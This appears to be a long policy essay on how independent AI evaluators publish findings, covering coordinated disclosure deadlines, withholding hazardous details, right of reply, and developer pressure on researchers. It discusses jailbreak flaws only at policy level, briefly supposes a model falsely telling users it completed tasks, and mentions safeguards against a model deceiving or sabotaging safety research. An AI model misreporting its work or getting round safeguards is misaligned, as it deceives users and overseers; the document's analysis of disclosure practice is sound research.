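The committee's current guidance is less strict in places. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* says authors should avoid agreements that interfere with their access to data or their ability to publish independently. Authors should declare any restrictions on submitting a report, and a journal may ask to see the contract in confidence. Journals that do so could catch some of the false statements Kasenda and colleagues found.

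Restrictions remained common after the rule. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found explicit restrictions on publication in 29 of the 32 fully company-sponsored trials they examined from 2012 and 2013. That count includes a simple right to review, so many of these restrictions would not have broken the editors' rule. But binding comments in almost a third of the whole sample suggest that researchers continued to accept considerable interference.

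AI has no obvious equivalent of these editors. A drug company wants its trials in respected journals because doctors read them, whereas an AI evaluator can post a report on its own website and a developer can quote it in a system card. Evaluators could agree not to give developers approval rights over their reports, but a developer could then hire a group outside the agreement. The refusal would be more effective if customers or regulators ignored reports that a developer had the power to block.

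### The Meta election studies

A company can also influence the public record without the right to approve what is published. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, let outside academics study how its platforms affected people during the US presidential election. Facebook (2020) said the researchers would record their plans and hypotheses in advance and publish in freely available journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

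The academics could publish without the company's approval and took no money from it. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who helped lead their team, called this "crucial to our independence", as Kurt Wagner (2020) reported for Bloomberg.

Michael Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and staff of the academics' team. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said that future projects should not copy the arrangement. He described it as "independence by permission", a phrase he explains in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). He put it more harshly in his commentary, writing that independence by permission "is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model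 for research on big tech?*

Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data. The academics could have seen it by becoming temporary employees, but they refused, to stay independent. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could also stop work that threatened users' privacy or the company's legal obligations, and it did not let the academics invent and test new features. The academics could measure what happened when people left Facebook or saw posts in chronological order, but not whether a different design would have reduced polarisation.

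The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but probably would not volunteer information. One group wanted data on who followed whom, but Meta refused to provide it. After the journal *Science* accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher said the group could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

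The order of publication may have helped Meta too. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, having told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Wagner's suggestion that someone could see this as an attempt to weaken the case for regulation. He also gave an innocent explanation, which was that these experiments were the easiest to analyse and a leading journal was more likely to accept them. The academics agreed to the order, and many early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

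The project planned 17 papers, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published a working paper from it more than four years after the election. The early results could dominate the debate without anyone suppressing the later ones. In 2023, a legislator deciding how to regulate social media had to rely on the papers available at the time.

The academics can point to strong safeguards. They had the final say over study design and the interpretation of results, and they recorded their plans in advance, which would have made it hard to hide a result. They also hired their own publicists. When Meta wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the papers came out, the academics objected and Meta held it back. Tucker defended their independence before Wagner gave his verdict, but their later conduct supports that defence. Wagner himself concluded that Meta had mostly kept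 its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

Wagner's criticism and the academics' defence can therefore both be right. The academics could be independent in everything they did, but Meta decided whether the project could happen and which data they could use. Another company, or Meta in another year, could offer worse terms or refuse.

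### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like drug companies and Meta, AI developers profit from a product, control information that outsiders need to judge it, and can write contracts that limit publication. Such contracts can be common for decades without readers knowing about them, as they were in medicine. The Meta project shows that control of data and timing matters even when researchers can publish whatever they find.

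The numbers from medicine do not transfer to AI. Drug companies often design and pay for the trials of their own products, while METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. A drug company therefore has more opportunities to influence a study than a developer that can only review METR's report. But a drug company must disclose failed trials to the FDA if it wants approval, whereas an AI developer and its evaluators may be the only ones who know of a damaging result.

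Outsiders can also repeat some AI tests much more easily than a drug trial. If a developer blocks a report on a released model, another group may find the same problem within weeks using an ordinary account. Blocking works better when the findings concern unreleased models or events inside the company, because nobody else can repeat the work.

AI developers sometimes have better reasons for secrecy than drug companies do. A negative antidepressant trial rarely helps anyone cause harm, but a detailed report on how a model assists with cyberattacks might. A withheld AI report is therefore not always a sign of bad faith, and counting all withheld reports would overstate how many developers blocked to protect their reputations.

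To measure selective publication in AI as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants, researchers would need a complete list of assessments and their results, including those that developers stopped, and the reason each missing report had not appeared. Evaluators could supply some of this information if their contracts allowed it, but an evaluator that has promised to let a company withdraw silently cannot name that company. The 80% blocking rate in the invented example is therefore only an illustration, and the true rate could be far lower.

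## When should a developer be told before publication?

An independent group can tell a developer about its findings without needing permission to publish them. But if nobody sets a publication date, the group may end up waiting for permission anyway, because the developer can delay the report by not answering.

There are good reasons to give notice. The developer may know of an error the group has missed, a flaw may endanger users until someone fixes it, or details in the report may help a reader cause harm. But these reasons justify sharing different things, with different people and for different lengths of time.

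### Errors that the developer could catch

Small differences in how a model runs can change its test score a lot. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, tested AI systems on office work such as reading charts and querying databases. One model scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100 when run through three different hosting companies. They later found that the first company accepted only four images per request, though the test required up to thirteen, and that the second cut answers off at an eighth of the length it advertised. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference, but a reader who saw only the first score could have badly underrated the model.

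Either company could probably have pointed out its limit if the researchers had asked. A developer may also know that it updated a model halfway through a test, or that a researcher has misread a log, as METR misread the agents' messages in the Hugging Face investigation.

For an accuracy check, a group needs to share its factual claims, the model version and settings, and enough transcripts for the developer to verify the claims. It should send these to technical staff who can recognise a mistake. It doesn't need to share its recommendations or ask for comments on its tone. One or two weeks should usually be enough; METR, for example, gave four companies a week to read its *Frontier Risk Report*. If the group rejects a correction, it can print the developer's objection and explain why it disagrees.

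### Why security researchers set deadlines

Publishing a flaw that endangers users may help attackers before the developer can fix it. Software researchers usually handle this risk through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and publish after a set time.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, adopted a fixed disclosure deadline after its researchers were disappointed by letting the company responsible for the software decide when to disclose a flaw. They had done this for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived (Google Project Zero, 2019). Attackers were meanwhile finding many of the same flaws, so keeping a flaw quiet did not necessarily keep users safe.

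Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, Project Zero waits 30 days after the release for users to install the fix, then publishes the details. If a vendor releases a fix on day 47, for example, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the vendor commits to releasing one within another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

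A vendor can't stop Project Zero from publishing by ignoring its report, because the date doesn't depend on a reply. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and its own assessment of the vendor's response without waiting for the deadline. It has made 10 exceptions to its deadline in 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, which it kept private for 216 days. Frequent exceptions would have taught vendors that they could negotiate.

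Vendors usually meet the deadline. Between February 2015, when Project Zero began offering extensions, and July 2025, they fixed about 85% of reported flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 flaws, about 3%, before users could get a fix. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they do not show how quickly the same vendors would have acted without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritised its reports over those from researchers who set no deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from vendors giving other researchers' reports less priority.

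In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Its main purpose is to alert companies that build the vendor's software into their own products, since they may be slow to pass on a fix. In November 2026 the public list of these announcements, *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), was still active and included reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

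In AI, readers would also know from such announcements when to expect a report, and could more easily notice if one were blocked. Google, itself an AI developer, has urged all researchers to adopt deadlines and says it expects to be held to the same standard.

### Flaws in several developers' models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, proposes a disclosure system for AI. According to a summary by Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which has long campaigned for protections for researchers, the paper argues that many researchers never report the AI flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many. It therefore calls for central infrastructure to pass on reports, guidance for outside evaluators and legal protection for those who report flaws.

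AI has a greater need for a central reporting system because some methods of defeating safeguards work on models from several companies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system in which organisations would subscribe to tags, so Meta could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model and a government agency could follow everything related to cybersecurity. Researchers would not have to work out whom to notify.

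In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on the 2025 proposal. They examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two had a question about whether the researcher had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports consider this information critical for deciding what to fix first.

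Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that lets researchers send one report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. Researchers choose the recipients and can download the report without sending it. Security researchers tried early versions with flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They leave policymakers to consider how long researchers should wait before publishing.

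Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. For a flaw in several AI models, a reasonable compromise is to send the technical details only to developers that have to fix something, and a general warning to everyone else. All the developers should get the same deadline, because if each could negotiate its own extension, the slowest would decide when the public learned about the flaw.

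Project Zero's rule needs one important change for AI. When the deadline passes, a group should publish the finding and its evidence, but it may have good reason to leave out the working prompt. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because they usually need considerable skill and further work to turn a report into an attack. But anyone can paste a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards into the chatbot.

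Disclosure deadlines for AI flaws could often be shorter than 90 days. A developer can update a chatbot on its own servers for all users at once, and may replace the model within three months. For a model with downloadable weights, a fix may never reach people who already have a copy, so a long wait protects fewer users.

### Details that could help someone cause harm

Some information stays dangerous after the developer fixes the model. If a model gives a tester a workable method for making a toxin, the method will still work after the model stops giving it out, so the tester should not publish it even after a disclosure deadline has passed.

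*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, sets out the Canadian AI safety institute's proposal for withholding hazardous details. Under the proposal, evaluators share information by default. If they withhold test data, they should still describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples, so that readers can judge the test.

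The Canadian advice separates three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need detailed findings to fix its model. A group can therefore give the developer details it will never publish, and still not let the developer decide what else to remove from the public version.

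The institute also wants evaluators to hold back part of each test so that developers can't train on it. A developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones, so evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of each test to reduce the risk substantially.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the results of biological safety tests into information that can be public, information for trusted experts and information that stays internal. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. In doubtful cases, this default favours secrecy, whereas the Canadian one favours publication. Either is defensible for a detail about making a virus more dangerous. The industry's default would be much harder to justify for the fact that a model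 failed a test, because that fact gives an attacker little help and may be what customers most need to know.

A developer shouldn't decide alone which details are hazardous, because it could label anything embarrassing as hazardous. A group without its own experts could ask an outside specialist or a government institute to review the sensitive passages. The reviewer should see only those passages and give a reason for each proposed cut.

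### Findings without a patch

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, including any behaviour that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This breadth is useful for collecting reports, but it doesn't mean researchers should keep every flaw private for three months.

Suppose a group finds that a model often tells users it has completed a task when it hasn't. The developer may need to retrain the model, which could take months and still not fully work. Users are already relying on the false claims, and they can protect themselves by checking the model's work once they know about the problem. Attackers gain almost nothing from the report. It makes sense to give the developer a week or two to check the report for accuracy, but waiting for a fix would mainly prolong the harm.

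Developers may also deny that the behaviour is a flaw. Project Zero rarely disagrees with software makers about how serious a flaw is, but people often disagree about when a model should refuse a request or how much it should flatter a user. Stanford HAI reports that at the 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a version of coordinated disclosure that includes a process for settling disputes. If publication had to wait for that process to end, a developer could use it to block publication. The group could instead publish on time and add the decision later.

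Criticism of a company's conduct gives even less reason to wait. If a developer promised to test every model before release and then skipped a test, no patch will change what happened, and publishing the fact doesn't endanger anyone. The company should still have the chance to correct a wrong date or produce a missing document, as it would if a newspaper were about to publish the same story. A few days will often be enough. A group might reasonably give no notice if it had evidence that the company would destroy records or try to identify a confidential source.

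### The right of reply

Stenstrom and colleagues state that they did not tell the vendors whose systems they compared about the tests, consult them about the method or offer them a right of reply before publication. The vendors therefore could not lobby for a better score or prepare for the tests. The researchers also accepted no free or discounted access, and their employer, Iterate.ai, paid the full $246 bill for running the models.

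Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the eleven systems in the comparison belong to its competitors. The test questions are also private, so readers can't check them. Both facts make a right of reply more valuable. GLM, a system that scored 41, failed 23 tasks because it added extra text around a properly formatted answer. Stenstrom and colleagues deserve credit for acknowledging that less strict software would have accepted most of these answers, but GLM's developer might have raised other objections. The researchers had good reason not to change the marking rules after seeing the scores, but they could have printed the developer's reply next to the unchanged score.

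The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. In 2023 its researchers scored ten companies from public information, then gave them a chance to dispute the scores. Eight did, asking for an average of 8.75 more points out of 100, Fortune (2023) reported. A company's request for a higher score is weak evidence that the score was wrong, so the researchers still had to judge each objection.

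*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer procedure, in which researchers ask companies to submit reports on their own practices, then score the companies and work with them to clarify their answers. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index submitted reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled the information for the other six.

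This cooperation produces information that the public would not otherwise have. When companies first submitted reports in 2024, the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because they disclosed things they had kept private. But the 2025 index took a year to complete, partly because of the extensive contact with companies. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the process. That may be fine for an index meant to encourage disclosure, but it would be a serious problem in a safety test.

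The Future of Life Institute asks AI companies for information before grading their safety practices, but its published method includes no step in which they see or correct their draft grades. According to its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute sent a survey to nine companies on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Five companies replied, and a panel of independent experts then graded all nine.

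This protects the experts from pressure over their judgements, but a short accuracy check would still have been useful. The published report gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in the text and C in the table of results, an inconsistency OpenAI would probably have noticed. The institute could have shown each company its own entry for a few days, accepted factual corrections and refused to discuss the grades.

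### Publicity and patched test cases

Critics of prior notice point out that a developer can use the time to protect its reputation by briefing friendly journalists or publishing a flattering account of the problem first. A group can limit this, though not prevent it entirely, by keeping the notice short, withholding its conclusions and reserving the right to publish early if the developer does. Some of the developer's preparation also helps readers, who may learn more from an informed reply in the first news stories than from a hurried denial. If the group only needs to check a few facts, it can send a list of questions instead of the report.

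A more serious objection to advance notice is that the developer may change the model so that the group's examples stop working, then claim that the problem never existed or that it has been fixed. If the developer has really fixed the problem, notice has served its purpose. But the developer could block only the exact prompts in the report and leave the underlying flaw in place.

Before contacting the developer, the group should save dated transcripts and record the model version, ideally leaving a copy with another institution that can confirm the original result. It should also keep some test cases secret and run them after the fix. If the model handles the disclosed cases perfectly but fails many of the secret ones, the developer has mostly fixed the disclosed cases rather than the underlying problem. The group can then report the results from before and after the fix so that readers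 can see what changed.

### A timetable for one finding

Suppose a university team finds a way to disguise requests so that chatbots from two developers, A and B, write working attacks on hospital software. The team makes 200 attempts with each chatbot. B has publicly claimed that its safeguards block such requests. The team adopts Project Zero's 90-day deadline, though a shorter one might also be reasonable.

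| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before notice | The team saves its transcripts and sets aside 50 disguised requests that it will show to neither developer. | The team |
| 0 | The team sends both developers its method, sample transcripts and the publication date. It also alerts a government AI institute. | The team chooses the recipients and the date. |
| 7 | The team announces that it has reported a safeguard flaw in both products and will publish on day 90. It doesn't describe the method. | The team |
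| 14 | The period for factual corrections ends. A shows that 40 of the team's 120 successful attempts used a version it had already withdrawn. The team removes them, and A's failure rate falls from 60% to 50%. | A supplies the evidence; the team decides whether to correct the result. |
| 21 | The team reports that B's public claim was false, with B's reply and without the method. | The team controls the finding and B controls its reply. |
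| 40 | A releases a fix. The requests it has seen no longer work, but 10 of the 50 secret ones do. The team tells A the number without revealing the requests. | A chooses the fix; the team decides whether to call the flaw fixed. |
| 60 | A releases a better fix, and only one of the 50 secret requests works. | A chooses the fix; the team reports both results. |
| 80 | B asks for two more months but won't commit to a date for its fix. The team refuses. | The team, under the rules it sent on day 0 |
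| 90 | The team publishes its full findings, both developers' replies and a list of the corrections it made. It leaves out the working requests and the attack code. | The team, after an outside security specialist has reviewed the hazardous details |
| After B's fix | The team lets vetted researchers use the working requests to repeat the test. It never publishes the attack code. | The team and the specialist |

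A's users have had 30 days of protection by the time the team publishes, as they would under Project Zero's rule. B's users are still at risk on day 90, but they and hospitals have known since day 21 that they can't rely on B's claim. If the team learned that criminals were already using the method, it would give both developers seven days to fix the flaw instead of 90.

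## What can a developer do to researchers whose findings it dislikes, and what protects them?

The university team in that example needed only ordinary accounts from the two developers. A developer could still close those accounts, accuse the team of breaking its terms of service, send a lawyer's letter or tell reporters that the test was wrong. Technology companies have taken each of these steps against outside researchers or critics. But the best-documented cases come from social media or involve critics of a company's conduct, and few involve people who test AI models.

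### Suspended accounts and unanswered applications

A developer's terms of service give it wide power over anyone who tests its released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the research into their models' flaws, including attempts to get past safeguards. A company could sue researchers who broke these rules or close their accounts, often without explanation or appeal.

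Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during work in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so readers cannot check why the companies acted.

They did describe one case. The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so a researcher can quickly lose hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this description is partly his own.

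Midjourney also warned in its terms that if anyone knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues consider this a deterrent to research on copyright. A researcher who deliberately produces copyrighted images to test a model could reasonably worry about the clause, even though it is aimed at infringers.

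A refusal to grant or renew access is harder to document than a suspension. Several companies offer selected researchers deeper access to their models, but Longpre and colleagues say these companies often don't tell applicants when they are rejected. An applicant who hears nothing cannot know whether the company disliked an earlier paper or had too many applications. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its programmes. This suggests favouritism, but it does not show that OpenAI punished its critics.

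These risks can affect what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive for researchers to test mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more provocative images. Some researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many researchers have worked on Meta's Llama models because they can run the downloaded weights themselves and have no account to lose.

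This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone the risks had deterred completely, so it could understate the problem. The authors also wanted companies to change their policies, which gave them a reason to emphasise the obstacles.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. At the time, it was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a rival company, to stop its conversion into a for-profit business. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counts at least seven recipients, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. Most of them campaign on policy or monitor companies' conduct rather than test models.

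On 19 August a process server came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma with demands from OpenAI. Johnston was the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog with an income of less than $75,000 the previous year. The group had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. OpenAI demanded to know who had funded the group, when and how much they had given, and asked for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Complying would have exposed Johnston's sources to the company they had criticised.

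Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish and follow safety frameworks. During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at dinnertime. It requested his private communications about SB 53, even though the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

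Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports him saying that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff to serve a subpoena was standard procedure. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. He said OpenAI had subpoenaed the other nonprofits because they too seemed to oppose its restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing.

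OpenAI had some reason for its suspicion, since Musk had a commercial interest in obstructing the company and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk funded it, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI's demands for every donor's name and every message about a bill went well beyond its stated concern.

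Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

Encode refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more by October 2025. Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI had requested. In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to buy the company said the court was reconsidering because of the scope of OpenAI's demands. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

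OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. It later won the case because Musk had sued too late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions* (2026). The outcome did not depend on who funded OpenAI's critics.

The subpoenas still did harm. Free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which a small group without such help would have had to pay. When Johnston later applied for insurance against legal costs, every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, but the lack of insurance left the Midas Project more exposed to any later legal action.

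### Facebook, X and the researchers who studied them

Social media companies have acted more directly against people who study their products. In 2020 the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook. That October, Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its research tools.

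Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users. Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said the company was trying to silence research that drew attention to problems on its platform. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, so Facebook could not blame the regulator for its decision, though its privacy concern may still have been sincere. Facebook never sued the researchers, and volunteers could keep using the extension.

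X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit whose studies had found more antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech on X after Elon Musk bought it. In July 2023 X accused CCDH of improperly accessing data, selecting posts to make the platform look worse and running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law.

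A federal judge in California dismissed X's suit on 25 March 2024 and wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". EFF describes the suit as a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to burden critics with the cost and stress of defending themselves, whether or not the company wins. X appealed, and EFF and other organisations asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

The law protected CCDH, but only after eight months in court. A university or a well-funded nonprofit might be able to sustain a case that long, but a group the size of the Midas Project might withdraw its report instead. The case also shows that a company can present a dispute over criticism as one about data access and contracts. An AI developer could make similar claims against researchers who break its terms of service to test a model.

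### Public rebuttal

Developers can also argue back. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

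Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

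The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general, who would enforce the law, would not say whether there was an investigation.

This kind of rebuttal helps readers because they can compare both arguments with the published framework. They cannot check the judgement of OpenAI's internal experts as easily. The rebuttal also led Fortune to move OpenAI's denial higher in the article on the day it appeared, and to change the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

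A rebuttal is less useful when it concerns the researcher's motives. During the dispute over the subpoenas, Kwon wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued OpenAI, which he said raised questions about its transparency. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston answered that the group had existed for 19 months and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Musk first sued in February 2024, so the dates do roughly match, but that is very weak evidence of a connection and has no bearing on whether the Midas Project's reports were accurate.

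The subpoenas evidently did not silence Johnston or Calvin, since both publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex six months later. Other groups may have been more cautious, but nobody can count the reports they decided not to write.

### Pressure without threats

The Midas Project could base its claim on public documents, so OpenAI could not withdraw the access it relied on. A group that tests unreleased models has more to lose because it needs the developer to give it access again.

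A harsh report could reduce an evaluator's future access even if the developer never threatens it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited to test each new model, and that the relationship ends the first time it isn't invited. It can expect an average of nine more evaluations. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 70%, and later chances return to 90%, the average falls to seven (0.7 × 10). A group using an ordinary account would lose very little by publishing the same finding.

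An evaluator that believes harsh reports put future invitations at risk might soften a conclusion to please a developer that would have invited it back anyway. METR's restraint in contesting redactions may be an example, although METR did not say that any company had threatened to exclude it.

Developers also have reasons not to drop a critical evaluator, since doing so could attract more attention than the report itself, especially if the evaluator is well known. METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports, and only five months later Anthropic took in an embedded METR team. This is good evidence that one harsh report need not end a relationship, but Anthropic would have found METR harder to replace than a small university team.

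An evaluator can reduce the pressure by agreeing in advance to test several future models, with publication rights that don't depend on the results. The developer would then have to break a contract to punish an unfavourable report, instead of quietly choosing another evaluator. Working with several developers also helps, unless they all react badly to the same report.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

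Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbor and a technical safe harbor for outsiders who test released models in good faith.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would not use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against them for getting past technical protections. It would also waive any terms of service that prohibited the research.

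Researchers had some reason to fear a lawsuit over testing. In early 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI and was not an independent evaluator, but the filing showed that a developer might describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, so the technical safe harbor would commit developers to making reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and to restoring accounts suspended by mistake. Researchers could appeal through a transparent process. Developers could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might harm their interests.

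In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users and stop if they came across private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The proposal is based on a review of seven companies' policies in early 2024:

| Company | Had a researcher access programme, at least in part | Gave users a reason for enforcement | Had an appeals process | Longpre and colleagues knew of suspended researchers |
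|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No |

Existing legal protections mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and did not cover testing whether a chatbot would write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher could follow every published rule and still lose protection if the company decided they had acted in bad faith, so Longpre and colleagues considered removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

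OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though exactly what these terms covered remained unclear. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the authors' summary, Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise.

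The review covered GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which their developers have since replaced, so it is now mainly useful as history. Terms can also differ between a company's chatbot and its API. Before starting a test, a researcher should read the current terms for that product and save a dated copy.

A company that adopts a safe harbor in full can waive its own right to sue, but it cannot protect researchers from criminal prosecution. In some places it may be illegal to make a model produce certain images, even for research. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy does not clearly extend to all safety testing. A safe harbor also would not have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas, which had nothing to do with testing its models.

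### Misuse disguised as research

Developers have good reasons to restrict some tests. A researcher who asks a model how to make a poison may send the same request as a poisoner. If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would quickly learn to say the same.

Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor would judge people by their conduct. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection, so malicious users would face the same legal risks as before. This is a good answer for legal protection, but protecting accounts from suspension is harder, because a company that leaves an account open may discover the user's real purpose only after the model has given dangerous help.

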